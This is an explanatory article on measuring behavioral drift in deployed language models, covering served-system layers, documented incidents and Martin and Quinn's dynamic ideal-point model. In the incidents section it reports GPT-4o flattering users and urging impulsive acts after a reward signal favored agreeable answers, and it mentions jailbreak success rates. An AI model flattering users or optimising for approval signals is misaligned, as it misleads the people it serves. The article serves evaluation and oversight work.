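# Tracking behavioral drift in AI models across versions and continual updates

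## What can change in a deployed model, and what it means to measure it

Behavioral drift is a change over time in how a deployed AI model responds to the same inputs. The models discussed here are large language models, which generate text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Most people use them through a chat app, while software developers use them through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. In both cases, the model runs on the provider's machines, the provider can change it at any time, and users see only the model's name and its answers.

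Many people need a deployed model's answers to stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists developers whose applications may break, researchers who want to repeat an experiment, and regulators who assess a model once and assume that the API will keep serving it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that if a system has changed since the provider evaluated its safety, the published results may describe a version no longer in use.

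Political scientists have long worked on a similar problem. They want to know whether a judge or legislator has moved to the left or the right, even though the judge hears different cases every year and the legislator votes on different bills, and they have built statistical models to estimate this. Whether those statistical models can also track changes between versions of an AI model depends first on what is changing.

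### The layers of a served model

The "model" that users interact with is several parts working together. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "served system" for the whole configuration that produces the behavior. The term is useful because most of the parts can change separately.

A deployed model starts from pretrained weights, the billions of numbers that a provider sets by training a network to predict text. According to the 2023 essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pretraining takes months for the largest models and costs so much that providers never repeat it. A newly pretrained network only continues text. Fine-tuning, a further and much cheaper round of training, turns it into a chatbot and discourages outputs the provider does not want. Providers fine-tune regularly, so a deployed model's weights can change many times after a single pretraining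 run.

The system prompt can also change. This is text that the provider places at the start of every conversation, with background facts and instructions on how to behave. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company, which makes the Claude models, periodically revises the prompts in its apps, but the revisions do not apply to its API. The programmer Willison (2026) records in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 began with a prompt dated October 15, 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* includes later ones from January 18 and November 9, 2026. The November prompt instructs the model to take any dose of a child's medicine only from the product's label. Adding or deleting a rule like that could change whether the model answers a dosing question with a number or a referral to a pharmacist, even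 if its weights stay the same.

A router picks which model handles a request. OpenAI had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead when the user had selected the automatic setting. Providers also set how long a reasoning model works before answering, and they can change its behavior without meaning to. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened this time for one model and accidentally cut one of the settings, which it restored on February 4.

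Filters are separate, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a filter that makes a less capable model, Opus 5, answer in place of Claude Fable 5 when a biology question sets it off. Anthropic retrained the filter in August 2026 and in its own tests cut these substitutions by about 85%. Users can see when a substitution happens, but Anthropic kept the name Fable 5 after the retraining, even though many health questions that Opus 5 had been answering now went to Fable 5. Because the filter is separate from the model, a count of refusals can mix the model's own with the filter's. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents a marker on filter refusals in the API, which helps a tester separate the two. Filters also differ by host. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering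 to GPT-5 models by default, and that OpenAI's own API does not have it.

The last thing that can change is the software and hardware that run the weights. A host may quantize a model, meaning that it stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, or it may change its chips or code. OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in two GPT-6 models on September 25, 2026, three days after their release, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations (OpenAI, *Changelog*). Even without such changes, identical requests are processed differently, because other users' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic and successive requests may run on different processors. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities it returned for the next token fluctuated around their averages.

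### Names, snapshots and silent updates

Whether a change shows in a model's name depends on the kind of name. A snapshot is a name, often including a date, that should always refer to one fixed model. An alias is a name that the provider may point to a new model. OpenAI pointed its alias "chat-latest" to a new model in August, October and November 2026. Google swaps the model behind its "latest" names with every new release and gives two weeks' notice by email. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under DeepSeek's name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months.

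A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. "Claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for a dated snapshot, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped including dates in snapshot names between the two releases. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes confusing the two as a common misconception.

Under an alias, every layer can change, including the pretrained weights. Under a snapshot, the weights should stay fixed, but the layers around them may not. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with small visible effects. In an app, the system prompt can change too. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the provider's account of what has changed. Of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, two published a central list of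 which snapshot each alias currently points to, and none offered a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports much the same from the documentation of 13 developers and hosts, and adds that when behavior varies, an outsider cannot cleanly attribute the variation to any one mechanism.

A silent update is a change to a served model that the provider neither announces nor shows in the model's name. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant a new response style in May 2026, it kept the name but published a notice the same day, so the update was not silent. Under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, an unannounced change to a filter would count as silent even if the weights stayed the same.

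Most changes of this sort are sudden, since a provider replaces one frozen version with another on a particular day. They can still look gradual from outside. During a staged rollout, the share of users on the new version rises over days, and a series of small updates behind one alias may look like gradual change to anyone who tests once a month. Actual gradual change would come from continual learning, in which a model keeps updating itself from new observations while it serves users. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this with the current practice, in which users interact with a frozen model for months until the next one replaces it. Whether change is sudden or gradual affects the choice of statistics, because a method that assumes small steps will tend to blur a large one.

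### Disposition and capability

A capability is something a model can do. A disposition, usually called a *propensity* in the technical literature, is something it tends to do, such as refuse, flatter or take a side. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction. What a model can do and what it tends to do can differ because fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it. The two are also easy to confuse in a test. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a case in which neither of two versions of GPT-4 could tell whether a number was prime. The earlier version nearly always guessed that it was and the later one nearly always guessed that it was not, so a test made up entirely of primes made this change in guessing look like a collapse in arithmetic.

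Dispositions are also hard to score. More capability is generally better, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that a model can have too much or too little of a disposition. For example, a model has to be willing to take a side to be useful as a debate coach, but always taking sides would make it unsuitable for a civics class.

### The same 100 questions, put to two versions

Suppose a tester writes 100 contested policy questions, such as whether cities should cap rents or whether states should abolish cash bail. The tester asks version 1 of a model, and later version 2, each question in a fresh conversation, and scores an answer 1 if it takes a side and 0 if it does not. Each question is an item, and the share of items that score 1 is the response rate. Say the rate is 30% for version 1 and 45% for version 2. Very different patterns of change across the items could produce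 those two rates.

| | Both take a side | Only version 1 does | Only version 2 does | Neither does | Answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 30 | 0 | 15 | 55 | 15 |
| Case B | 20 | 10 | 25 | 45 | 35 |

The last column shows the share of a fixed set of requests on which the outcome differs between consecutive versions. *RADE* (2026), a paper on running language models safely, proposes this share as a drift statistic. It is 15% in case A and 35% in case B, although the response rates are the same in both cases. *RADE* acknowledges that the statistic misses some changes. If version 1 favored rent caps and version 2 opposes them, both answers score 1, so the statistic counts no difference. To detect that change, the tester has to score which side the answer takes, which measures a different disposition.

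A latent trait is a single unobserved number for each version, written θ, meant to explain the whole pattern of answers. Suppose the 100 questions are ordered from those where almost any model will commit to an answer to those where almost none will. A version's θ marks how far along this order it tends to go. If the 15 new answers in case A are to the next 15 questions in the order, a single change in θ explains the whole difference. In case B, version 2 has become more forthcoming on 25 questions and less so on 10, which one number cannot reproduce unless much of the change is chance. Some of it may be, since a version given the same questions twice will not always answer them the same way.

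Two versions are not enough to work out the order of the questions. In item response theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such scales, the analyst estimates the items and the trait together from the answers of many test takers. If next year's tester replaces half the questions, the raw response rates will no longer be comparable, but two values of θ still might be, provided that the shared questions work as they did before.

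Tests run through an app and through an API could show different amounts of drift between the same two models, because the app adds its own system prompt. Anthropic's app prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 allows the model to decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue, a line that Willison (2026) identified as new in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. A tester who asks 100 questions in the app and insists on "yes" or "no" is partly testing that line, while someone who sends the same questions through the API is not.

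Researchers could respond in three ways. They could estimate each version's position on a latent trait and let that position change over time, as political scientists do with judges. They could test directly whether the distribution of responses has changed, without estimating a trait. Or they could argue that different versions can't be placed on a single scale, because an update may change what the questions measure as well as how the model answers them.

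## Documented changes in deployed models

Researchers who disagree about how to measure behavioral drift mostly accept the same evidence that it happens. Some of that evidence comes from outsiders who put the same questions to a model at different times, and the rest comes from companies that explained a change after users complained. Companies have little reason to write about an update that nobody minded, so small or welcome changes probably outnumber the ones described below.

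### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known measurement comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Both models ran ChatGPT at the time and are now long out of date. The researchers sent all four snapshots the same prompts through OpenAI's API, using the default system prompt. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, close to zero. The table gives their main results in percent.

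| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labels a number prime or composite | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Correctly counts "happy" numbers in a range | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Answers a sensitive question directly | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Answers it inside a jailbreak prompt | 78 | 31 | 100 | 96 |
| Picks an option on an opinion question | 97.6 | 22.1 | almost all | almost all |
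| Writes code that runs as returned | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Writes code that runs without the extra text | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |

The 1,506 opinion questions were multiple-choice and came from public opinion polls. GPT-4 chose an answer to nearly all of them in March but declined to answer most of them in June. For example, when asked whether the United States would become less important in the world, the March snapshot gave an opinion, while the June snapshot replied that the question was subjective and that an AI has no personal opinions.

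GPT-3.5's response rate rose by only 2 percentage points between March and June, but 27% of its opinions changed, far more than when Chen and colleagues ran either snapshot twice. Similarly, GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June snapshot got some questions right that the March one had missed and made new mistakes elsewhere. This pattern is closer to case B than to case A in the earlier example of 100 policy questions.

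The sensitive questions were 100 requests that a model is not supposed to answer directly, and the researchers labeled every response by hand. Between March and June, GPT-4 became more cautious and GPT-3.5 became slightly less cautious. GPT-4 was also more resistant in June to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. Its average response shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining why it would not help.

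The coding result depends on whether extra text around the code counts as a failure. The test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a practice site that automatically runs submitted code, and the prompt asked for code only. In June, GPT-4 put triple quotation marks around its code, probably to make it display properly in a chat window, and the site could not run it. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June snapshot solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for March. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code, and a developer who fed its answers directly into another program would have noticed only the decline.

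Formatting changes could also make a model appear to improve. In a question-answering system built on LangChain, a software framework, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The March snapshot had found at least some of the right answers, but LangChain could not read them because they were not in the required format.

### Whether GPT-4 had lost a capability

The prime-number result drew the most attention but was the weakest. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested 500 prime numbers and reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that only GPT-4's default guess had changed, the confusion of disposition with capability described earlier. On a list of primes, always answering "prime" scores 100% and always answering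 "composite" scores zero, so a change in the default guess was enough to produce the drop.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, which produced the table's figures of 84.0% and 51.1%. The June figure fits the objection because that snapshot labeled nearly every number composite, and half of them were.

The March figure looks more like real ability, but it is less impressive than it seems. The new composites were a random sample from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had prevented this shortcut by excluding any number with a factor below 30. The responses that Chen and colleagues print are consistent with the shortcut. The March snapshot correctly rejected 16,450 and 9,175 on their last digits,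 but when it had to divide 4,323 by 3, it wrongly found a remainder. This doesn't prove that the snapshot relied on the last digit, and the score alone can't show whether it did. In a sample of eight responses that the researchers read closely, the snapshot reached the right conclusion in seven, and they judged its logic mostly sound.

The happy-number test is better evidence that GPT-4 lost a useful behavior between March and June. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. The task was to count the happy numbers in a short range, and a count is harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer. In March, an instruction to reason step by step raised GPT-4's accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6%. In June, the same instruction raised it only from 32.0% to 35.2%, because the model ignored the instruction and replied with just a number. The average response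 length fell from over 2,000 characters to 10.

Even this does not show that the June snapshot could not work through the steps, since fine-tuning can suppress a capability without removing it. A differently worded prompt might have brought the steps back. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is little comfort to users, whose prompts and software stop working either way. The dispute matters less to anyone tracking dispositions, because they are measuring what the model does by default. The drop in how often GPT-4 answered opinion questions is a real finding even if a better prompt could have reversed it.

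The two snapshots were frozen, so anyone who switched from one to the other got the whole change at once. Its cause is harder to establish, because nobody outside OpenAI could check which part of the training was responsible. Chen and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, and some of their tests support this. When they asked for an answer in square brackets, the share of acceptable responses fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. But the June snapshot did use the brackets and failed because it capitalized the answer, so the drop may be another effect of strict scoring. On three simple formatting instructions, the two snapshots differed by no more than 4 points, although the June snapshot did markedly worse when given two of them together.

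Many users had been convinced for months that GPT-4 was getting worse, and some suspected OpenAI of cutting costs. OpenAI denied it, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that Zaharia did not think the paper showed this. Complaints like these are little more than a reason to investigate, because people who use a chatbot heavily discover more of its limits, which can feel like decline. When users complained about Claude 3 in April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server was loading the same unchanged model file and running the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024).

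### Changes that companies traced to a cause

Providers can compare a change in a model's behavior with their own records of what they altered and when. Almost every account that names a cause therefore comes from a provider, and outsiders can rarely check it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a change that came from training. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals rates the model's responses and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For the April version, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and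 OpenAI thinks this signal, combined with several other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the model's sycophancy. The results of its standard evaluations and a small user trial were good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Many users then reported the flattery, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to soften the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

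To an outside observer, the behavior increased over two days and then returned to its earlier level in two stages, first through a change to the prompt and then through a change to the weights. A tester who sampled the model once a month could have missed all of it. OpenAI was confident that the update as a whole was responsible, but less sure about the individual changes in it, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. It called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes said too little. By then, it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the name GPT-4o.

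Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI that answers posts on the social network X, changed for a much narrower reason. In May 2025 it began to talk about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts. The replies stopped within a few hours, but reporters had been asking about them for more than a day before xAI gave an explanation. Its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, blamed an unauthorized edit to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14 that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's claim that whoever made the edit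 had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes.

Grok's behavior changed abruptly in both directions. Of the incidents described here, this one is the simplest to attribute, because it followed a single edit to the system prompt. xAI's account involves no change to the weights. A test of Grok's political position that morning would have shown a dramatic shift, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the underlying model had changed. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on so that outsiders could see later edits.

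Three overlapping infrastructure faults caused Claude's performance problems in August and September 2025, according to Anthropic's postmortem, which InfoQ summarizes in *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A router mistakenly sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for longer texts. A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the choice of tokens in some answers from three models. A fault in the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

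An unofficial condensed copy of the postmortem, learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), reports that the corrupted answers sometimes had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English text. The compiler fault could remove the most probable next token from consideration. The fault had existed for months, but a workaround from December 2024 masked it until engineers removed the workaround in August. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

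The routing fault began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made the fault much worse, and two days later it peaked at 16% of requests. Such a fault is hard to detect from average scores. If a misrouted request scored 20 points lower on some test, the average over all requests would have dropped by 0.16 points in early August, too little for an ordinary evaluation to detect, and by 3.2 points at the peak. Individual users could be affected much more than the average because the routing was "sticky", so someone whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have the next ones sent there too. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

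Each fault started on a particular day, but together they looked like a slow and erratic decline. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that users noticed the problem before Anthropic's own checks detected it. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for reports that helped it isolate the bugs. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes two of the company's reasons for being slow. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The attribution is detailed but incomplete for Sonnet 4. The condensed copy records that Anthropic reversed the change behind the compiler fault for that model as a precaution, although it had not managed to reproduce the fault there.

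A similar tangle followed in the spring of 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about Claude Code to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It restored the old default on April 7.
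- On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, which left the model forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16, it told the model in the system prompt to keep most final answers to 100 words or fewer. It removed the line four days later.

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks and found no harm. Engineers later deleted lines of the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found that the limit caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. This is about as close as any of these accounts comes to a controlled experiment, since the engineers varied one line and kept the model the same. The idle-session bug took more than a week to find, partly because an unrelated display change suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff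 might have seen it.

The three changes affected different users on different dates, so together they again looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its API was never affected, so a researcher who tested the same models there would have found no drift.

The company's explanation also changed. Fortune (2026) reports that executives first attributed the complaints to two deliberate changes already listed in the public changelog, and only later published the account of three engineering missteps. That account included a bug that the first explanation had not covered.

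### A habit that grew over several releases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a change that emerged gradually, unlike the incidents above, which were all eventually traced to a start date. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more often with each generation. No evaluation score dropped suddenly, and a single "little goblin" in an answer was harmless. The pattern became hard to miss only after several releases.

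The available figures are secondhand. According to The Deep Feed (2026), a news digest, use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. By GPT-5.4, two thirds of mentions came from the 2.5% of traffic in which users had chosen the model's "Nerdy" personality. If those numbers are right, the word was nearly 80 times as common there as in the rest of the traffic. A reward signal meant to reinforce the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with creature metaphors. Some of the resulting text was then included in later fine-tuning data, which spread the habit to answers for users who had never picked that personality.

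Users and employees both noticed the increase. The behavior still changed in steps, with each new model, but the steps were small and went in the same direction, so this is the closest documented case to gradual drift. The habit is also trivial and easy to count. The mechanism isn't specific to goblins, and a tendency to flatter or hedge could presumably spread in the same way without a particular word to search for.

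### What outsiders can record and trace

Outsiders have no list of changes to consult, but they can look for changes by asking a model the same questions over a long period. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, did this with GPT models for 18 months, through December 2025. Using the same prompts throughout, they gave the models the chemical formulas of a fixed set of compounds and asked for each compound's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through the material. They ran the model ten times per compound, took the most common answer, and computed the typical size of the error in electronvolts (eV).

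| Model | Average error (eV) | Largest departure from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| A GPT model fine-tuned on materials data | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

GPT-4o's figure stands out because its error shifted on a single day, November 20, 2024, by what the researchers describe as nearly half a unit. They detected this clear step because they had kept their test fixed. They call the update undocumented, but the source they cite is OpenAI's own page of GPT-4o snapshots, which lists a release with that date. If they were testing an alias that moved to the new snapshot, the change was an ordinary release they had not been following, and using a pinned snapshot would have avoided it. The jump may also not account for the whole figure, since a 43% departure from an average of 1.9 eV is about 0.8 eV, which is larger than the jump.

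The smaller figures are harder to interpret. Venugopal and colleagues acknowledge that the 13% for the fine-tuned model could reflect changes on OpenAI's side or the model's own randomness. The largest deviation from an average also tends to grow with the number of tests, even if nothing changes. The evidence therefore supports one sudden change in one model, but it is unclear whether the others drifted.

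Even a pinned snapshot, requested by its dated name, can run on dozens of server configurations. OpenAI's older API could return a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code for the configuration of the servers that produced it. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), researchers used a single account to send one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of several OpenAI model names between March 11 and May 10, 2026. The steadiest of them, the GPT-4o snapshot of May 13, 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared on only 18.8% of the answers. These fingerprints don't show whether behavior changed, since two configurations may well give the same answers. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint as deprecated and left it out of its newer API, so outsiders have lost one of their few clues about server changes.

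The attribution problem is worst for safety evaluations. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 ICML paper, lists what an outsider would need to connect a safety report to a live service: the exact version the company evaluated, the version the API now serves, and a clear account of which changes prompt the company to re-evaluate or to narrow its earlier claims. None of the seven model developers and six hosting companies in its sample documented all three.

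Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored, seven published quantitative safety results and six compared one version with another. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names. But the average provider earned only 16.4 of 37 points for disclosure. One person assigned the scores, though a coauthor checked the evidence for them. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine had terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that forbid competitive uses in language broad enough to discourage independent testers.

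Besides its analysis of documents, the ICML paper reports four small tests on live systems. In one, the researchers repeated requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. The others compared services hosting the same model, DeepSeek V3, compared languages within one deployment, and examined answers that steer away from a risky request without refusing it. Behavior varied over time and in all the other respects tested. A tester who switched languages between two dates could mistake the variation between languages for drift.

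Statistical tests can show that a served model has changed, but finding out which layer changed is much harder. OpenAI and Anthropic took days or weeks to do this in their own systems, even with full access to the records.

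## How courts and legislatures are scaled when positions move

The US Supreme Court hears new cases every annual term, so a justice's voting record can change either because the justice's position has moved or because the cases are different. *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Martin and Quinn, 2002) introduced the model that researchers most often use to tell these apart. The model treats each vote as noisy evidence of the justice's ideal point, a position on a single scale from liberal to conservative. The ideal point is the latent trait here, and each case is an item.

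### Why percentages mislead

The simplest measure of a justice's politics is the percentage of liberal votes in each term, but that percentage can change because the cases changed, even if the justice's views did not. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a justice who consistently holds that police may search a home with a warrant but not without one. If nine of ten searches lack a warrant in one term and nine of ten have one in the next, the justice will side with the defendant in nine cases the first term and only one the second, and will appear to have moved sharply to the right.

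Epstein and three colleagues had used percentages in a 1998 study of civil liberties cases. They tried to correct for changes in the cases by subtracting the change in the median justice's percentage since the previous term from every justice's score. Martin and Quinn objected that without an estimate for each case, nobody can tell whether such a correction is the right size. The study also treated each percentage as exact, although some were based on few cases, and it treated a justice's terms as unrelated, although people's outlooks usually stay somewhat consistent from year to year.

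### From two distances to a probability

Martin and Quinn start from a simple account of how a justice decides. Every case offers two outcomes, affirming the lower court's decision or reversing it, and each outcome has a location on the scale. Call these locations *a* and *r*, and the justice's ideal point θ. The farther an outcome lies from θ, the less the justice values it, and the loss is the square of the distance. Each value also includes a random amount, which stands for everything else that might affect the vote. The value of reversing minus the value of affirming is

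z = (θ − a)² − (θ − r)² + ε

where ε is the difference between the two random amounts. When the squares are multiplied out, θ² appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

z = (a² − r²) + 2(r − a)θ + ε = α + βθ + ε

Here α stands for a² − r² and β for 2(r − a). The justice votes to reverse when z is above zero. If ε has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the probability of a vote to reverse is

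Φ(α + βθ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

For example, suppose affirming would leave the law at 0 on the scale and reversing would move it to 1. Then α is −1 and β is 2.

| Justice's ideal point θ | α + βθ | Probability of voting to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2 | 2% |
| 0 | −1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 84% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 98% |

The probability is one half at 0.5, midway between the two outcomes. This cut point always lies at −α/β, so for a given β, α determines where the case divides the justices.

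The size of β determines how sharply the case divides the justices. If the two outcomes were at 0.45 and 0.55, the cut point would still be 0.5, but β would be only 0.2. The justice at −0.5 would have a 42% probability of voting to reverse and the justice at 1.5 a 58% probability, so their votes would reveal little about their positions. The sign of β shows which outcome is more conservative. Martin and Quinn code each vote only as reversing or affirming, without labeling it liberal or conservative, and estimate the sign of β from which justices vote together.

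Educational testing uses the same equation, with θ as a student's ability, α as the easiness of a question and β as how well the question separates strong students from weak ones. Martin and Quinn changed it by letting θ vary over time.

The estimates summarize how justices vote, which may differ from what they believe. If justices sometimes vote strategically, θ will partly reflect that strategy and could move when their colleagues change, even if their beliefs stay the same.

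### Fixing the scale and its direction

Votes alone can't determine the numbers on the scale. If every θ doubles and every β halves, βθ stays the same in every case, and so does every probability. The probabilities also stay the same if every θ and every β changes sign, although this would move William Rehnquist, one of the most conservative justices, to the other end of the scale. The zero point is arbitrary too, because adding 1 to every θ leaves the probabilities unchanged if each case's α falls by that case's β.

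Martin and Quinn solve this with Bayesian prior distributions, which describe how plausible each value is before the analyst looks at the data. The priors for α and β are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Most justices have the same prior for their position just before their first term. For nine justices with clear reputations, Martin and Quinn instead chose prior means ranging from −3 for William Douglas to 2.5 for Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, with a variance of only 0.1. These nine priors set the direction of the scale, with liberals negative and conservatives positive. They apply only to a justice's starting point, so votes can still move the estimates far from them.

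Because the priors set the units, a score of 2 does not mean "twice as conservative" as a score of 1. Scores from different versions of the model also aren't strictly comparable.

The model also needs an assumption about moves that all the justices make together. If all nine moved one unit to the right over a summer, their votes would look the same as if they had not moved and every cut point had moved one unit to the left. Epstein and colleagues explain that the method attributes any such pattern to the cases. It can therefore detect that one justice has moved relative to the others, but not that the whole Court has moved.

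### A random walk between two extremes

An analyst could assume that a justice's position never changes, as educational tests assume about ability during an exam. Or the analyst could estimate each term separately, as if a justice's position last year were no guide to this year's. Martin and Quinn thought the first assumption too strong and the second implausible, and chose a prior in between:

θ(t) ~ N(θ(t−1), Δ)

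A justice's position this term is last term's position plus a random step, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance Δ. This is a random walk, and Δ is called the evolution variance. If Δ is 0, the position is constant. As Δ tends to infinity, the positions in different terms become independent.

The researcher chooses Δ, the variance of each step, in advance. Martin and Quinn set it to 0.1 for every justice except Douglas, which makes a typical step about 0.3, the square root of 0.1. The variances of independent steps add up, so the typical distance from the starting point after ten terms is 1. Steps to the left and right are equally likely, so any trend in the estimates must come from the votes. Douglas was so far to the left, and heard so few cases at the end of his career, that the model needed a Δ of 0.001 to estimate his path reliably. Several other justices still showed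 clear trends when Martin and Quinn reduced their Δ to 0.01.

### Estimation in three steps

The first version of the model covered 3,450 cases, each with its own α and β, and more than 400 positions, one for each justice in each term. No formula gives the joint distribution of so many unknowns, so Martin and Quinn used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that generates a long series of plausible values for all of them. It splits the unknowns into groups and draws new values for one group at a time, treating the current values of the others as known. Each round has three steps.

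1. **Latent utilities.** Given the current α, β and θ, each z has a normal distribution with mean α + βθ and variance 1. The actual vote reveals whether z was above zero. The program therefore draws a value from the part of the distribution above zero if the justice voted to reverse, and from the rest if the justice voted to affirm. This turns yes-or-no votes into ordinary numbers.
2. **Case parameters.** With every z and θ filled in, z = α + βθ + ε is a simple regression for each case, with at most nine data points, one for each justice. The program draws α and β from the distribution that this regression and the prior imply.
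3. **Positions.** With z, α and β filled in, the program draws each justice's whole path, from first term to last.

The third step, called forward filtering and backward sampling, accounts for change over time. The program first moves forward through the justice's career. Suppose that after last term's cases, the estimate of θ was 1.0 with a variance of 0.1. The justice may have moved since then, so the program adds Δ, also 0.1, and the variance rises to 0.2. Suppose this term's cases on their own suggest a position of 0.4, also with a variance of 0.2. The two are equally precise, so the new estimate is halfway between them, at 0.7, with a variance of 0.1. If this term had brought more cases, or cases that divided the justices more sharply, the new evidence would have counted for more. This forward pass is called filtering because each estimate uses only the evidence up to that term.

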